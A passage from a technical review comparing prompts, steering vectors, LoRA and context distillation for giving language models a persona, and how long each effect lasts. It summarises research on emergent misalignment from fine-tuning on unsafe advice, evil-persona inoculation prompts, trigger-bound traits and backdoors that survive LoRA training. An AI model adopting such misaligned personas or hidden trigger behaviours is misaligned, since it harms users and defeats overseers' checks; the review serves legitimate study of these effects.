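| Gemma 2 2B, steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that LoRA changes personality most but harms ability, while in-context examples do little harm. The averages support this only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, LoRA and examples lowered scores equally, and neither lowered Llama's scores much. Steering did by far the most damage, lowering Gemma's score by 45 points when it made the model more agreeable. A fall that large probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer.

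Some differences between the routes depend on the trait. No route raised openness by more than 0.24, perhaps because the models were already open and had little room to change. LoRA raised agreeableness by 0.97 in Gemma and 0.95 in Llama, while examples in the prompt raised it by only 0.50 and 0.32. But the prompt contained examples of all five traits, so the prompted model had to work out which ones to imitate, whereas each LoRA adapter was trained only on the trait it was meant to learn.

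The study also calculates a stability score from how much results varied across benchmarks. Examples scored 0.0366, LoRA 0.0363 and steering 0.0326, and these differences are too small to guide a choice. The stability score is also hard to interpret, because the most stable combination, steering toward conscientiousness, lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 43 points.

### What a self-description leaves out

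Prompts are very good at changing what a model says about itself, but its behavior may not change to match, so asking the model is an unreliable way to check its persona. *Personascope* includes an extreme case called Thor, a character that some misaligned models had adopted in an earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute. The prompted model gave its name as Thor in all eight trials but refused all 40 harmful requests.

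The gap also appears with ordinary traits. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) used prompts to make models more agreeable or more self-controlled. Answers to personality questionnaires reliably revealed which models had received such a prompt, but behavior in practical tasks mostly did not. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) asked 11 models about themselves in one session and tested their behavior in another. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions more distinct in half of the model-task combinations. They did not make the descriptions better predictors of behavior in any model, and made them worse predictors in the two models where the match had been good.

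Both studies used only prompted personas, so the gap could be specific to prompting. Maiya and colleagues tested their trained characters without relying on self-descriptions. They told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and to show it in an answer without naming it. A judge model then guessed which trait the model had chosen. Over 25,000 answers, this gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained to be loving. So training changed how the models answered as well as what they claimed about themselves. Nobody ran the same test on prompted or steered versions, which would have shown whether this effect depends on the route.

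A model can also change its behavior in ways that a persona test doesn't measure. GPT-4.1 deeply adopted the identity of Marie Curie with almost no value drift, but the drift score mainly measures harmful behavior. It would have stayed near zero even if the prompt had made the model more cautious or more devoted to science.

### Amount of training or choice of route

If one pirate is more convincing than another, the owner needs to know whether a few more examples would close the gap. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical advice, for example, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$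 the rate on another subject. Across many training settings, the two rates roughly followed a straight line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit, converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. It maps 16% to −1, 50% to 0 and 84% to 1.

Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8. A lightly trained model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If more training raised the first rate to 84%, the second would rise to 62%. The model would have moved along the same line, with only the amount of learning changed. Another method that also reached 84% on medicine but only 42% on repairs would generalize the behavior differently. It would lie on a different line, with the same $\alpha$ but a slope of 0.3.

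Changing the learning rate, the length of training, the weight decay or the rank of LoRA mostly moved models along the same line. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice, no schedule produced a clearly better aligned model that had learned the training data equally well.

This can be reconciled with the success of early stopping, which removed misalignment while keeping most of the coding skill. The probit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 93% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to 80%. The last part of learning a task can therefore bring a large increase in misalignment even if the model stays on the line.

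The choice of layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained. Steering produced the strongest unsafe behavior at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, though the measurements were noisy and came from one model. A vector and a weight update at the same depth can therefore generalize differently.

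Mukherjee and colleagues did not test prompts, but the Voldemort scores allow a rough comparison of the same kind. The short system prompt gives GPT-4.1 a higher identity score than ordinary fine-tuning does (0.85 against 0.72), but less than half the value drift (0.18 against 0.41). If the two versions differed only in how strongly they adopted the persona, the one with the higher identity score would also show more value drift. More of the same prompt would therefore not turn the prompted version into the fine-tuned one. The long system prompt scores higher than both, so this is evidence that the versions differ in kind, not that prompts in general leave values unchanged.

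Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers became less evil as questions got further from its training data. They report no such trend in models prompted with an evil persona, and take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a prompt that asks for an evil character applies to every subject, while the fine-tuned models saw bad examples on one subject, so the difference may come from the breadth of the request. Second, Li and colleagues kept only questions to which a prompted model had already given an evil answer, which makes prompted models more likely to show no trend. A fairer test would put the same narrow examples in the prompt, as Afonin and colleagues did, and check whether misalignment also decreases as questions get further from those examples.

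## How long the installed behavior lasts

The shop owner wants the model to talk like a pirate until the summer sale ends. The persona could fade sooner, in the middle of an answer or over a long conversation. It could also disappear when a customer opens a new chat, or when the owner trains the model on something else. Or it could continue after the sale, because removing a prompt or a steering vector does not undo everything it has already changed.

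### Steering a single token

Steering usually adds the vector at every token of the answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, studied what happens when steering stops after the first token. They began with the mathematical question of when changing one token's activation can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values. Suppose the last token of the customer's message has weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$ (before the weights are scaled to sum to one), and an extra prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. The steered token can replace both if its new weight and value are

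$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, suppose the last token has weight 1 and value 2, the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and a value of 1. With the prompt token, the head outputs (4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6)/8 = 3. Without it, the last token must be steered to weight 4 and value 5 to give the same output, (4×1 + 4×5)/8 = 3.

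One vector has to produce both changes, so Zhu and Zhu require that some direction in the activations change the token's weight without changing its value. This condition is easy to meet in a large model. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the weight.

The same vector also works for some later tokens. It matches the prompt's effect exactly if a new token's query differs from the original only in directions that keep the relevant weights in the same proportion. This condition excludes at most two dimensions, and for queries that don't meet it, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of queries that do. Longer prompts and more steered tokens exclude more dimensions, and in OLMo 3 7B they generally made the match worse. The proof covers one layer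 and assumes the prompt leaves the other tokens' activations unchanged, so it doesn't establish that a steered model and a prompted one write the same text.

Zhu and Zhu then tested behavior, using ordinary difference-in-means vectors. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, in two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a math problem either in a box or in plain text. Steering only these tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, with less damage to general knowledge or math.

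The math tasks are the best evidence that the effect lasts, because the model writes out its reasoning first and formats the answer long after the steering has stopped. In these tasks, prompting worked well for boxed answers, which the models seem to prefer anyway, but steering worked better for plain ones.

The effect could last because later tokens attend to the keys and values of the steered token, or because the steering changes the first words, which then influence the rest. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry", and a refusal naturally follows that word. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate these two explanations. A further experiment could separate them by keeping the steered token's keys and values but replacing the opening words with those of the unsteered model.

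### When the model corrects itself

Continuous steering doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering every token of the answer toward something irrelevant. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it toward body positions, it began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the steering was still on.

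Llama restarted like this in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. In four smaller models, fewer than 1% of answers contained a restart that led to a better attempt. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials. They also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones. Setting these to zero cut the rate of restarts by a quarter, to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce successful corrections.

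Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, so the model need not be detecting the steering itself. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer. The copy tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Steering therefore makes corrections rarer and less successful.

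The text already in the context also explains part of the improvement after a correction. Under steering, answers with no prepared opening scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance, continuations of a relevant passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The passage was as long as the corrected text, so having relevant text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from a change inside the model.

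The text already in the context can therefore prolong the effect of brief steering or counteract constant steering. Steering toward a formal tone is probably less likely to make the model correct itself than steering toward an irrelevant topic, because a formal tone doesn't conflict with the customer's question. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for tone.

### How a prompt fades over a conversation

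A system prompt stays in the context for the whole conversation, but its share of the context shrinks. If a head attended equally to every token, a 30-token instruction would get half of the head's attention after 30 further tokens and 1% after 2,970.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's trace disappears from the activations. The study gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and compared the activations along that text. Because the text is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens, it had shrunk roughly as

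$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. Two unrelated sentences faded at the same rate as two that differed by one word, although the difference between them was larger to begin with. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the texts about 2,000 tokens, so the exact rate may not hold for a large assistant in a long chat.

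This measures only the trace inside the model. In a real conversation, the assistant's earlier answers also stay in the context, and each formal answer is another example of the style. These examples could keep the style going after the instruction's own trace has faded.

In practice the behavior fades. In the best-known early study, Li and colleagues (2024) let copies of LLaMA 2 70B talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that they found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that they suspected the cause was declining attention to the system prompt.

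*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50-turn conversations, using instructions from real chats, such as making every response snarky. Another model checked each answer. With one instruction in the first turn, the share of answers that followed it fell by 26% on average over the conversation. The drop was 38% with three instructions given together and 63% with three added one at a time. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single instruction. It is a lightweight model, and larger current ones may do better.

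When the user replaced the instruction mid-conversation, the models followed the new one as well as they had followed the first. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a recent instruction. But the models often got worse at following the new instruction faster than they had with the first, so the earlier text does seem to matter. If the shop's assistant becomes too casual, repeating the instruction should help for a while.

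Models can break instructions for reasons other than forgetting them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found violations in six-turn conversations that filled at most 6.3% of the context window. This may be partly because models adapt to the latest message at the expense of the original request.

### What the model drifts toward

As a prompted persona fades, the model goes back to its usual character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Over time, the models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and closer to those of the same model without a persona, even though every conversation fit within the model's context window. This happened faster when users asked for help with tasks such as planning a trip than when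 they interviewed the character. A shop's assistant mostly gets requests for help with tasks.

The models' safety changed in the same direction. At first, models playing a character followed more harmful requests than ordinary models did, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. The risk is therefore greatest in the first round, and a test run only then would overstate the average risk of a long conversation.

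Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that a model's usual character, which comes from training, also changes. They took snapshots of a real programming session of 1,242 user turns, gave them to 23 models as context and asked personal questions. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no favorite programming language might name Python after the session. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower, on a 3-point scale of how much they sounded like an assistant, than the same models did after meaningless text of the same length.

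The change often appeared by the first snapshot rather than building up steadily. Summarizing the conversation, as coding tools do to save space, did not reliably remove it. Inserting one short exchange with a reminder of the assistant's role and a sample answer restored the usual tone in nearly all the models tested. Results from control exchanges suggest that this works by resetting the tone in general.

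By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that coding conversations are stable and that drift is most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy. That study tracked a direction in the activations during the conversations, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with an unrelated question. A model could remain a steady assistant while coding and still answer differently when asked about itself.

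Training therefore makes a behavior permanent only in the sense that the weights stay the same, because the current context still affects how strongly the behavior appears. None of these long-conversation studies compared a prompt with a vector or a LoRA adapter for the same behavior, so they don't show whether the behavior fades more slowly with a vector or an adapter, or by how much.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

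When a customer opens a new chat, the software can insert the same prompt again, at the cost of processing it each time, or the owner can train the prompt's effect into the weights. The usual method is context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt $c$ and a query $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The other copy, the student, sees only the query, and training adjusts its weights $\theta_c$ to match the teacher's probabilities:

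$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the teacher starts its answer formally 90% of the time and the student 10%, the divergence for that choice is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. Training pushes this value toward zero. The thought patch served a similar purpose but matched activations at one matrix, whereas distillation matches the model's output.

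Training averages over many questions because a student trained on only one may learn just that answer. A developer usually has a model write these questions about the prompt, which is slow and must be repeated whenever the prompt changes.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network, with 309 million parameters, to convert a document into LoRA updates in one pass. The network takes the activations of Gemma 2 2B as that model reads the document and outputs a rank-8 update for each section of up to 8,000 tokens. It was trained to minimize the same KL divergence, averaged over a large collection of documents. Once trained, it can process a new document without further training.

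The table shows results for questions that require combining facts from long documents. A score of 1 would match the original model's performance with the document in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.857 | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, layer by layer | 0.844 | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
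| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

The last row is an upper bound, since nobody knows a customer's question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to outperform their method if it used hundreds or thousands of generated questions, though it would take far longer. The times exclude training the second network, which is worthwhile only if the network is used on many documents.

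A weight update can store information from a text too long for the model's context window. After Doc-to-LoRA turned a 40,000-token text into an update, Gemma could recall a number hidden in the text, even though its context window holds only 8,000 tokens. But Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the update may also make the model assume that every question is about the document. The shop's assistant could then bring up lamps when a customer asks about parking. A more recent generator, described in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), produces the updates for all layers jointly. It did better than earlier generators but worse than a model that reads the text.

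Training can also build a steered behavior into the weights. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions at several steering strengths, from −0.3 to 0.3. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus proportional to the steering strength. They then used these rewards to train the model without the vector, so that it learned to behave as if steered, for instance by explaining things at a more expert level. On math and general-knowledge questions, this method controlled the behavior better than rewarding it directly, with no loss of accuracy.

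### Memory over many sessions

A returning customer brings a new conversation each time. Joining one Doc-to-LoRA update per session makes the adapter grow, and the updates dilute one another. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, keep a memory of fixed size instead and revise it after every session. Apart from a normalization step, each part of the memory changes as

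$$Q_t = (1-g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is what the network extracts from the new session and $g_t$, the gate, is a learned number between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.25 every time, only 6% of the original content remains after ten sessions. If it stays near 0, almost everything remains. The network can therefore keep a customer's name while it overwrites an old delivery address. It finally turns the memory into a rank-8 LoRA update of about 7 megabytes.

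Suri and Manocha combined this adapter with a simple search that adds relevant passages from earlier sessions to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about long conversation histories.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 21.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Retrieved text only | 40.6 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| Both | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

With the adapter alone, the models answer only about a fifth of the questions correctly, so most of the detail still has to come from the prompt. Joined Doc-to-LoRA updates did far worse, scoring between 1 and 4% on a smaller set of the same questions. The adapter also added about five points for Gemma and Qwen when the right passages were already in the prompt, so it seems to help the models use those passages.

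Full fine-tuning on each history scored 33 to 39% on this benchmark, better than the adapter. On a second benchmark, with histories 4.5 times as long, it scored only 5 to 8%, while the adapter scored about 15%. Suri and Manocha conclude that training on the history works poorly when the history is long. Part of the drop may instead be due to less training, because they trained for eight passes on the first benchmark and only two on the second.

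### A training prompt that weakens a trait

In context distillation, the student never sees the prompt during training, so it learns to behave as if the prompt were there. Inoculation prompting instead keeps a prompt in place throughout training, and that prompt asks for a trait the developer doesn't want. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the models did not show the broad misbehavior that training on such code can cause.

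The reason is probably the same as for the news items, where training did little because the prompt already made the answer likely. A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this explanation with its finding that prompts that brought out the trait more strongly before training left less of it afterwards. Relying on the prompt to bring out the trait is also a weakness of the method, because models often refuse to show it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several such prompts failed to produce the bad behavior in untrained models, and that asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

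The trait doesn't disappear completely. In the insecure-code experiment, the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back, and "You write insecure code" brought back some of it. The model had learned the trait but tied it to a kind of prompt, much as tags could confine the Hitler persona to tagged questions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow that trigger. It adds the inoculation prompt only to examples with the unwanted trait, and trains on clean examples under neutral prompts or ones that negate it.

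### What further training erases

Suppose the owner has fine-tuned the assistant to be formal and now trains it on next season's catalog. The new training could damage both the formal style and general abilities such as arithmetic. Most research on forgetting concerns abilities the model had before any fine-tuning.

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. Later work largely confirms that it forgets less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few values, in 12 settings, mostly in math and coding, and found that LoRA forgot least in nine. LoRA still causes some forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) measured 60.9% accuracy on the model's earlier skills after LoRA training, and 65.9% when a penalty discouraged changes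 that would harm those skills.

Forgetting less doesn't always give a better model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in a row. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, so it must have learned more in the first place.

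The difference may also come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces Biderman's result when each method uses only the rate at which it learns best. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less. Across all the rates tried, there was always a fully fine-tuned version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) as the original training. The published comparison is on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it shows that testing each method at a single setting can't establish which one forgets less.

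For the formal style, whether fine-tuned behavior survives later training matters more. Research on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger phrase switches on, gives some evidence. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), later full fine-tuning on an ordinary task tends to overwrite a backdoor, while LoRA training often leaves it working. If a formal style behaves the same way, the owner should add the new catalog with LoRA to keep the style. But the method that best protects the model's abilities may also protect a backdoor that someone wants to remove.

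### Undoing each change

When the sale ends, the owner wants the ordinary assistant back. Deleting the pirate prompt is enough for new conversations. In a conversation already under way, the earlier pirate-style answers stay in the context and act as examples, and a summary of the conversation may preserve their tone. The owner can add a new instruction, which should work well at first, or start a new chat.

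Switching off a steering vector has the same limitation. The software stops adding the vector, but the current conversation still contains the text generated with it and the stored keys and values of the steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu's results show that these can sustain a behavior through the rest of an answer. To remove every effect, the owner has to discard both the text and the stored keys and values.

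Subtracting a LoRA update restores the original assistant if nobody has trained it since, but undoing full fine-tuning requires a copy of the original weights. Deleting one customer's conversation is harder when an adapter was built from many sessions, because the sessions are mixed together. The owner would have to rebuild the adapter from the remaining conversations, which takes about ten seconds in Suri and Manocha's setup but requires having kept them.

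Without the original weights, the owner has to train the behavior away or suppress it. Contrary examples in the prompt were less effective at suppressing the Hitler persona when the model had been trained on it for longer. Further training may only hide a behavior, and the inoculated models show that good answers under an ordinary prompt don't prove it is gone. The owner should also test the assistant with prompts that resemble the training that installed the behavior, such as a customer message that opens with "Ahoy".

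Later training also makes a LoRA update harder to remove cleanly. Suppose the owner merged the pirate update $BA$ into the weights $W$ and then trained on the catalog, which added a further change $D$. Subtracting the pirate update gives

$$(W + BA + D) - BA = W + D$$

These weights differ from those that training the original assistant on the catalog would have produced, because the model learned $D$ while $BA$ was making it talk like a pirate. If the catalog's answers were in plain English, part of $D$ may be a push away from pirate talk, and removing $BA$ leaves that push with nothing to offset it. Preventative steering uses this effect deliberately, but here it would be accidental and might leave the assistant stiffer than it was before the sale.
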